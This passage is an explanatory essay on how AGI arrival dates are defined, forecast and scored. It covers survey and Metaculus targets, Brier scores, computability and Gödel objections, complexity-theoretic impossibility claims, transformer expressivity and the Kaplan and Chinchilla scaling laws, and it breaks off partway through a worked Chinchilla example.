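# The scientific basis of forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive

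## What a date for AGI claims and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could also do the accounts, write software and read the medical literature about as well as people who do these things for a living. Experts disagree about whether and when anyone will build one. Some heads of AI companies put it one to four years away, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the American research organisation RAND. The combined forecast in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers gives a 50% chance of meeting a stricter target by 2047.

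Nearly every forecast uses a few technical terms. Today's AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train a model, the developer repeatedly feeds it examples, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. That error is called the loss. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as several hundred programming problems, used to score AI systems.

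People can measure all of these, but nobody has yet observed AGI. Forecasters have to predict when it will arrive from the measurable quantities or from judgement alone, so how they describe it matters a good deal.

### What would count as arrival

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, which was new when The Next Web reported on it in April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This works as a mission statement, but it is hard to test a forecast against. "Most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages. OpenAI does not say whether the machine has to be cheaper than the person, whether the humans in question are average or excellent at the job, or who decides. OpenAI's wording also varies. *The OpenAI Mission*,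 by the co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, has "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous" ones, and a 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has "generally smarter than humans". A system could do better than most people in an examination and still need supervision every hour of a working day, so OpenAI could in good faith announce AGI in different years depending on which definition it used.

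Survey researchers need a more precise definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the latest from October 2023. They asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, and to leave aside work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

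An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and the full automation of labour should arrive close together. The combined forecasts, however, give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know the cause. It may be the wording. It may also be that only the labour question followed questions about particular jobs, including one about which job would be among the last to be automated, or that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. A 69-year gap between forecasts of nearly the same thing is a reason to read the exact question before reading any survey's answer.

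*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, gives a more detailed definition of AGI. In each mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. This definition does not require robots and, unlike HLMI, allows a machine that costs more than a person. A footnote gives a looser version, in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, with no cost limit, but the institute gives the two-part version as the question's definition. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the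 panel will agree that AGI exists, so the date would be later if panelists were slow to agree, even if the machines were the same.

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who submits one, goes furthest towards tests that a stranger could apply. The easier of its two questions was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* until the site renamed its target "weakly general AI". It requires one unified system to do four things that a typical college-educated person should find easy. The system has to pass a modest Turing test (persuading judges in conversation that it is human), score 90% on a set of sentence puzzles that require common sense, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the American SAT exam from images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

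The harder question requires things that at least some humans can do. A sister market on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists the criteria in full: a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, the assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, 90% average accuracy on a broad question-and-answer set with no subject below 75%, and 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt. In October 2025 the Metaculus median was October 2027 for the weak question (Anthony 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*) and June 2033 for the harder one. The two dates are more than five years apart, and journalists can call either of them "the Metaculus date for AGI". Both questions can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" from the developer that its system meets the criteria, so the outcome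 may depend on the word of the party with the most to gain.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive ability rather than by the jobs a system can do. A system must at least match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems out of 100, with ten points for each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system could score 90% while retaining nothing it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score does not directly predict automation.

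The last target, the automated coder, is narrower than AGI, but many AGI forecasts use it as an intermediate milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines it in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as the full automation of coding. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), the practical test is whether an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Companies are unlikely to run this test. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog complained that it was unclear which point the milestone meant and that labour law makes layoffs a terrible measure. The reader proposed comparing a firm's spending on AI with its payroll, which would at least leave records to check.

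| Target | Whom the machine must match or beat | At what | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI Charter | "humans" | most economically valuable work | nobody named |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | human workers, at lower cost | every task | nobody named; respondents judge feasibility |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | human workers, at lower cost | every occupation | nobody named; respondents judge feasibility |
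| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | majority of the panel |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | typical college-educated person | four tests, no robotics | demonstration, developer's statement or, in a dispute, a committee |
| General AI, Metaculus criteria via Manifold | at least some humans | four tests, one with a robot | demonstration, developer's statement or committee |
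| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | well-educated adult | ten cognitive abilities | anyone who runs the tests; 100% is AGI |
| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | an AI company's programmers | writing code | the company's own preference |

### Existing, in use, and changing the economy

Two people can agree on a definition of AGI and still give dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or working routines. Transformation begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment, national security or the balance of power between states. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

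Forecasters also have to estimate how long the gaps will last. American factories took decades to get productivity gains from electricity, and a developer might hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons. But software reaches its users over the internet almost at once, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI could help deploy itself.

None of the targets in the table belongs to the third stage. HLMI arguably comes before the first, because its wording is satisfied once somebody could build the machine, even if nobody does. The Forecasting Research Institute's version requires a product on sale, which is partway to deployment, and its date also includes the time its panelists take to agree. An automated coder could exist inside one firm for months before outsiders heard of it. If these dates are plotted on one chart, they therefore mark different points in the process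 as well as different machines.

Language models drafted most of the RAND review's text, and the researchers disclose this and say they checked and revised it. Two errors remain. Sarma and colleagues say that the question about full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues had told respondents to ignore adoption. The review also defines HLMI in the words of an older survey, as the ability to do most professions about as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither error undermines the review's three stages, but the original studies are a safer source for figures and question wording.

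### What lies behind a single year

A forecaster who is honest about an uncertain event spreads probability over all the years in which it might happen. The headline year is usually the median of this distribution, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. In August 2025 the community forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had its median in July 2032. It also gave a 25% chance to a date before the end of November 2027, a 25% chance to one after December 2041, and a 1.4% chance to one after 2199. The early 25% mark is less than five years before the median, while the late one is more than nine years after it. Forecasts are often lopsided in this way because the event cannot happen in the past but can always take longer. As a result, a forecaster who reports an average instead of a median will name a later year from the same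 beliefs.

Shortening a probability forecast to "AGI in 2032" leaves out nearly all of its information and makes it sound easier to refute than it is. The forecast gave a 50% chance that AGI would not arrive by August 2032, so its absence then would not refute the forecast.

A pooled forecast also doesn't show how much of its spread comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert is certain AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain it will arrive in 2060. Averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2030, and the figure stays at 50% until 2060. Two experts who each think 2030 and 2060 are equally likely would produce the same average, even though they agree with each other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts and the experts'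 own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts.

Published error bars may not show how much respondents disagree. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through them and averaged the curves. The narrow band around the 2023 average shows how precisely they know the average opinion, and they warn that it narrowed because more people answered, not because their views had converged. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends shading the middle half of the individual curves instead, which shows much more clearly how far apart the respondents are. Grace and colleagues also fitted the curves with a gamma distribution, which always rises to 100% eventually, so their averaged forecast excludes the possibility that AGI never arrives.

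The Forecasting Research Institute left room for it by asking a conditional question, one that assumes something else has happened first. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the plain probability one multiplies:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
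- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

On these numbers, even odds come later than the much-quoted 2050, somewhere before 2065 and perhaps around 2057. This estimate is rough, since the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians. The 2047 date for HLMI is also conditional, since respondents were told to assume that human science continues "without major negative disruption", which meant leaving out, for example, any risk they saw of a great war in the 2030s.

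### Scoring a forecast when the year comes

Once a deadline passes, a forecast earns a score. The usual one for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of a stated year, another gives 10%, and the year ends without it, the first scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the second scores 0.1² = 0.01. If AGI had arrived, the first would have scored 0.3² = 0.09 and the second 0.9² = 0.81. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

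Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating the chance worsens the expected score.

A score that works on average, though, is not much help with an event that happens only once. In the example, the 10% forecaster looks far better than the 70% forecaster, with a score of 0.01 against 0.49. But the 70% forecaster had allowed a 30% chance of this result, and results with a 30% chance are common. The outcome was three times as likely on the 10% forecaster's view as on the other (90% against 30%), so someone who had believed the two equally should now favour the 10% forecaster by three to one, which is some evidence but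 far from proof.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. One event cannot show this, because the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%. Even twenty separate events would provide only weak evidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of them a 70% chance should expect 14 to happen, but 10 or 18 would not be surprising. Asking about the same event with many deadlines does not help. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2035, every forecast of AGI by 2027, 2028 and so on up to 2035 fails together, and all of them amount to one piece of evidence.

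Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and they doubt that a good record on short-term questions carries over to an unprecedented one. The nearest substitute is to forecast intermediate steps toward AGI that will resolve soon. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task an AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The testing organisation METR tracks this measure, which defines a task's length as the time a skilled human would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, the median forecast already looked more likely to be too low than too high. This is evidence about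 the experts' near-term judgement, but only weak evidence about whether they are right about 2050.

### Five tests for a date

Nobody can score the final forecast until AGI arrives or the deadline passes. Until then, readers can examine how the forecaster reached it, mainly through five tests.

1. **A defined target.** Could someone who did not write the forecast tell whether the event had happened? Metaculus does well here, at the price of a target that many people would not call AGI. The OpenAI Charter does badly. A precise target is no evidence that the date is right, but without one there is no date to be right about.

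2. **A stated mechanism.** The forecaster should say what is growing, how far it has to grow, and why getting there would produce AGI. If something has to grow *R*-fold and doubles every *D* years, the wait is *D* × log₂ *R*. A thousandfold growth is about ten doublings, so five years at two doublings a year. The last step of the argument, from the threshold to AGI, is the easiest to leave out. A straight line through the two totals from Hendrycks and colleagues, 27% and then 57%, would reach 100% before 2030. But memory storage scored zero both times, and a line through two zeros never rises. Anyone who drew the first line would owe an account of what is going to move the second.

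3. **Measured inputs.** In the formula above, *D* often comes from data that other people can check. *R* is another matter, because nobody has measured the distance to AGI. If *R* is a million instead of a thousand, the wait doubles from five years to ten with every measured number unchanged. A forecast is only as empirical as its least empirical input, and a page of careful data on chip prices does not alter that.

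4. **An error range.** The range has to cover doubt about the inputs and about the mechanism too. The band around an average opinion is a poor substitute, as the AI Impacts survey shows, and so is a spread that comes from varying the numbers inside one model while taking the model itself for granted.

5. **Success on data the method was not fitted to.** With enough adjustable parts a formula can match any history, so a good fit to the past earns little credit. The fair check is to fix the method, let it forecast something that its author has not yet seen, and compare. A trend fitted to results up to 2023 can face the results of 2024 and 2025 in this way. If it passes, there is reason to trust it for the thing it measures over a similar stretch of time. The claim that this thing turns into AGI at some particular level still needs evidence of its own.

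## What the theory of computation says about whether AGI is possible

A forecaster who predicts when AGI will arrive assumes that a machine can do a person's cognitive work. The theory of computation is the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate and how many steps they need. People have used it to argue that AGI must be possible, that it is impossible, and that it is possible in principle but would take impractically long to build.

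### Turing machines and brains

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine simple enough to prove things about. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". Turing showed that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of the other machine's rules. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a finite tape.

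A problem is computable if some Turing machine always stops with the right answer. Some problems are not computable. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, it could be used to build a second program that takes in the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. If the answer is yes, the second program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the second program runs on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

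The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that Turing machines can carry out any definite procedure. Turing wrote that they can compute every "function which would naturally be regarded as computable" (quoted in Bishop, 2020). Nobody can prove this, because "naturally" is not a mathematical term, but all the serious rival definitions of a procedure have turned out to cover the same functions.

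The thesis is about procedures and does not mention brains. Bishop describes how many people went further and argued that if computers can adequately model the brain, it ought to be possible to program them to act like minds. This argument has three premises.

1. The brain is a physical system, and what people say and do in response to what they perceive depends on it.
2. A Turing machine can simulate the physics of the brain as precisely as that behaviour requires.
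3. A machine that responded to every situation as a person does could do the person's cognitive work.

If all three hold, some program can do what people do. The argument depends most on the premise about simulation. This premise is stronger than the Church-Turing thesis, and mathematics cannot settle it because it is a claim about nature. The noise in neurons supports it, since a noisy brain can hardly depend on infinitely precise quantities. AGI is defined by what a system can do, so the conclusion would still follow even if, as some philosophers argue, a simulated mind would not really understand anything.

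The argument shows that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it, how long it is or how fast it would run. How much computing power a brain amounts to is a separate, empirical question. Somebody could have made the same argument in 1950, and it would have been as consistent with AGI arriving in 1960 as in 3000.

### The objection from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that no computer can match the human mind starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms that a computer could list, that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and that never leads to a contradiction. For any such set, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement about numbers that cannot be proved from those axioms.

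The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), a defence of their position, sets it out roughly as follows. Suppose that a program M captures everything human mathematicians can establish. M then has a Gödel sentence, G(M), which is true but which M cannot prove. People can recognise that G(M) is true, so they can establish something that M cannot, which contradicts the assumption. M could have been any program, so no program captures human mathematical insight. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation of some kind, just not a kind that a Turing machine can carry out. This amounts to denying the premise about simulation without concluding that the mind is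 supernatural.

The usual reply is that people recognise only that G(M) is true *if M is consistent*, meaning free of contradictions, and M can prove that conditional statement too. To drop the "if", a mathematician would have to know that M is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about a program as complicated as a mathematician's brain. Even experts have been wrong about whether far simpler systems are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people correct when they notice them. But a program can also find and correct its own mistakes, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on a machine that is sometimes wrong.

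A weaker reply is that humans are finite too. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, argues that if human mathematical reasoning is a finite formal system, the same theorem covers it. That is correct, but Lucas and Penrose deny that human reasoning is such a system, so the reply won't persuade them. The online essay *Paradigms for computation* says it is too early to declare Lucas and Penrose empirically wrong, but predicts that computers' progress in mathematics will settle the matter against them. That progress doesn't directly refute their argument, since a machine could prove many theorems and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. But it does suggest that this inability matters little to the work that definitions of AGI are about.

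### A perfect agent that nobody can build

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that would apply to any agent, human or machine. They called it universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment that gives the agent observations and rewards. An environment can be anything from a coin-guessing game to a working life. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. By this measure, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well across many environments, especially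 simple ones.

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action that leads to the most reward on average across those programs' predictions. It needs no special knowledge of chess or medicine, because it would learn the rules of either from experience.

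No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program that fits some data requires knowing which candidate programs ever stop, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps for every action. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the equivalent of about 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is roughly 10^301.

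AIXI defines ideal behaviour precisely, but nobody can derive a date for AGI from it. Engineers will never reach the ideal, and they don't have to, since people fall far short of it too. A forecaster would need to know how people and today's systems score on the scale, and how fast the systems' score is rising. Nobody can calculate any of these, because K is uncomputable.

### When a computable problem takes too long

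Many computable problems are impractical to solve because the number of steps grows too fast with the size of the problem. Trying every setting of *n* on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which is 1,024 for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The tractable problems form the class P. The larger class NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. In sudoku, for example, filling in the grid may take many attempts, but checking it is quick (Quanta Magazine, 2023). If P and NP were the same, some algorithm would make it easy to break modern encryption and automate mathematical proof. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving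 it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove formally that building AGI, meaning systems with human-like or human-level cognition, is "intrinsically computationally intractable" in this sense. The paper concludes that any AI system companies build in the short run is at best a decoy.

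Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, so they call the result the Ingenia theorem. She has ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of data D, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a human did in it, a behaviour *b*. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(*n*)

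B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time, and A has to do better by only a small margin ε. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. These requirements are deliberately weak, because if meeting even them is intractable, full human-level behaviour should be harder still.

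To show that it is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver receives examples, each a string of *n* bits labeled 0 or 1, and must determine whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

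Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. We could give it the labelled strings, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and test the program it produces on fresh examples. If a perfect short program exists, the method will produce a program that beats chance within a few tries. If no perfect short program exists, every program it produces will fail the test. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method under the standard assumption that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem in NP.

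In his reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy says he thinks the proof fails where labelled strings replace human behaviour. He observes that D starts out as a record of what humans do and ends up as any source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. The appendix to the original paper requires a learner that succeeds "regardless of the distribution". A method that learns from human data might be useless on Hirahara's strings, in which case it does not solve an intractable problem and the contradiction disappears. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every possible source, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

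He supports this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every step follows as before, yet software learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same substitution works for telling dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivially learnable.

Defenders could answer that human behaviour is a special case, because people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so the data must contain some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people actually carry out arbitrary algorithms. Their working memory is small, and learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps they write down. Without those steps, the problem can become impossible for the uninteresting reason that the learner lacks necessary information, as when it has to predict a coded message without seeing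 the key.

Guerzhoy names two other obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to deal with the biases built into real learning systems. Image-recognition networks, for instance, learn well from natural images in large part because their structure suits such images, so their success on photographs doesn't guarantee that they would learn an arbitrary code. Guerzhoy presents these biases as an obstacle to a better proof, not as an error in the existing one, and he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable.

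The dispute has moved on only a little since. Guerzhoy's reply has appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest have restated the result in an article for psychologists, adding that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, but the article's main text does not address the objection about the data. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds a dilemma for anyone who believes that humans are physical and that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. Because evolution did produce it, they must accept either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This counts against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It is a weaker objection to the theorem itself, which is about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such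 examples.

The objection about the data seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The summary of a talk by van Rooij on the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek (2024) gives a more careful version of the claim than the paper's abstract. It describes learning a model of human cognition from examples as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Everyone who trains an AI system makes such assumptions, but it is still unknown whether they are good enough for AGI.

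### What a transformer can do in one pass, and in many

Mathematicians know more about the transformer, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. This suits modern chips but limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass.

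Merrill and Sabharwal made the limit exact in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They assumed that a transformer stores its numbers with a precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, and proved that a simple kind of circuit can do anything such a transformer can do in one pass. Each gate in the circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow with the input, but the number of layers may not. Computer scientists call the problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most computer scientists believe, then no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass, however much training it gets.

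A network with a fixed number of layers has difficulty tracking five cups through a long list of swaps. A person would follow the swaps one by one. A network can save time by merging neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that a thousand swaps take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) confirms that letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length is enough for problems of this kind. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that adding a long run of meaningless filler symbols to the end of the input does not take a transformer with a fixed number of layers outside TC⁰, whereas running the same layers repeatedly does extend what it can do.

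Current models have another way out. Before they answer, they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length *n*:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
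| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log *n* | little more, at most what a computer can solve with a tiny working memory |
| about *n* | every task of the cup-tracking kind, where the number of possible states is fixed |
| any fixed power of *n* | exactly the class P |

The key step in the proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. With enough steps, the limits of a single pass no longer apply. The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that so many passes through a large model are probably impractical. The proof shows only that suitable values for the model's parameters exist, and training may never find them. Guerzhoy found that a surprising share of sceptical arguments about language models reduce to this question of what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data.

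These limits show up in real models. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on small transformers, most with four layers, trained on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements and lists of 8 to 128 moves. The models that learned to write down the running arrangement solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased those notes just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had learned to answer without notes solved only the shorter lists. The researchers also tested publicly available reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, where erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This second result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems in a single pass, and a model that has always written out its steps may do badly without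 them even when they aren't strictly necessary.

### Why growth rates give no dates

Results about tractability describe how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger, but they don't give the number of steps for an input of any particular size. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(*n*/100) steps is exponential and counts as intractable, while one that takes *n*^10 steps is polynomial and counts as tractable. At *n* = 100, the exponential algorithm takes 2 steps and the polynomial one takes 10^20, which would take a computer that does a billion steps a second about 3,000 years. The exponential algorithm takes fewer steps until *n* reaches roughly 13,700, when both need more than 10^41.

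Complexity theory has some practical bearing on the limits of AI, since the four-layer transformers failed on lists that fit on one page. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes too far in concluding that it has none, but that conclusion does hold for forecasting dates. Even a flawless version of the Ingenia theorem would not show whether the situations people deal with are large enough for the growth to matter, and Merrill and Sabharwal give the same warning about their own limits on a single pass.

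The theory supports the conclusion that if a computer can simulate the relevant physics of the brain, some program can do what people do. The Gödel argument doesn't overturn this, and the Ingenia theorem, even if repaired, would rule out only learning from human data as a route to AGI. The work on transformers is the most relevant to timing. A model that needs more steps for harder problems needs more compute for every answer, and forecasters have to account for this compute.

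To derive a year from the theory of computation, somebody would have to prove a theorem with specific quantities, for example that training a system that meets a stated definition of AGI takes at least *N* operations. Dividing *N* by the size of today's largest training runs would give the missing growth factor *R* in the formula for the waiting time, *D* × log₂ *R*, and forecasters could then rule out every date earlier than the one the formula gives. Nobody has a theorem like this or a promising way to look for one. Computer scientists have studied the hardest problems in NP for more than fifty years without proving that even these lie outside P.

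## What scaling laws predict and what a theory of dates would have to add

No theorem gives the number of operations that AGI needs, so researchers have measured how extra computation affects performance. Their best-known results are scaling laws, formulas, fitted to experimental results, that relate a model's loss to its size, training data and compute. Developers use them to plan large training runs. Forecasters use them too, because a formula that has held over a wide range looks as if it can be extended to a future year.

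### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute. This means that each doubling of an input lowers the loss by the same percentage, which for parameters was about 5% when data was plentiful. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered.

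Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Most of the large models that followed had far more parameters than earlier models but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to a technical choice. Training works best if the adjustments to the model shrink towards the end of the run, but Kaplan's team had shrunk them on the same schedule for runs of every length, which distorted the results for shorter ones. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their forecast that a smaller model trained on more data would outperform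 Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, for the same compute. They built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, and found that it did.

Kaplan's team also predicted where their laws would fail. They expected data to grow so slowly that the loss predicted by the compute law would eventually fall below the lowest loss that much data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Two years later, Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. But if data grows as fast as the model, both losses fall at nearly the same rate and most of the contradiction disappears, so the apparent limit was largely a consequence of one way of training language models.

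### Working the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since "she opened the" could continue with "door" or "letter". The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

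The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give

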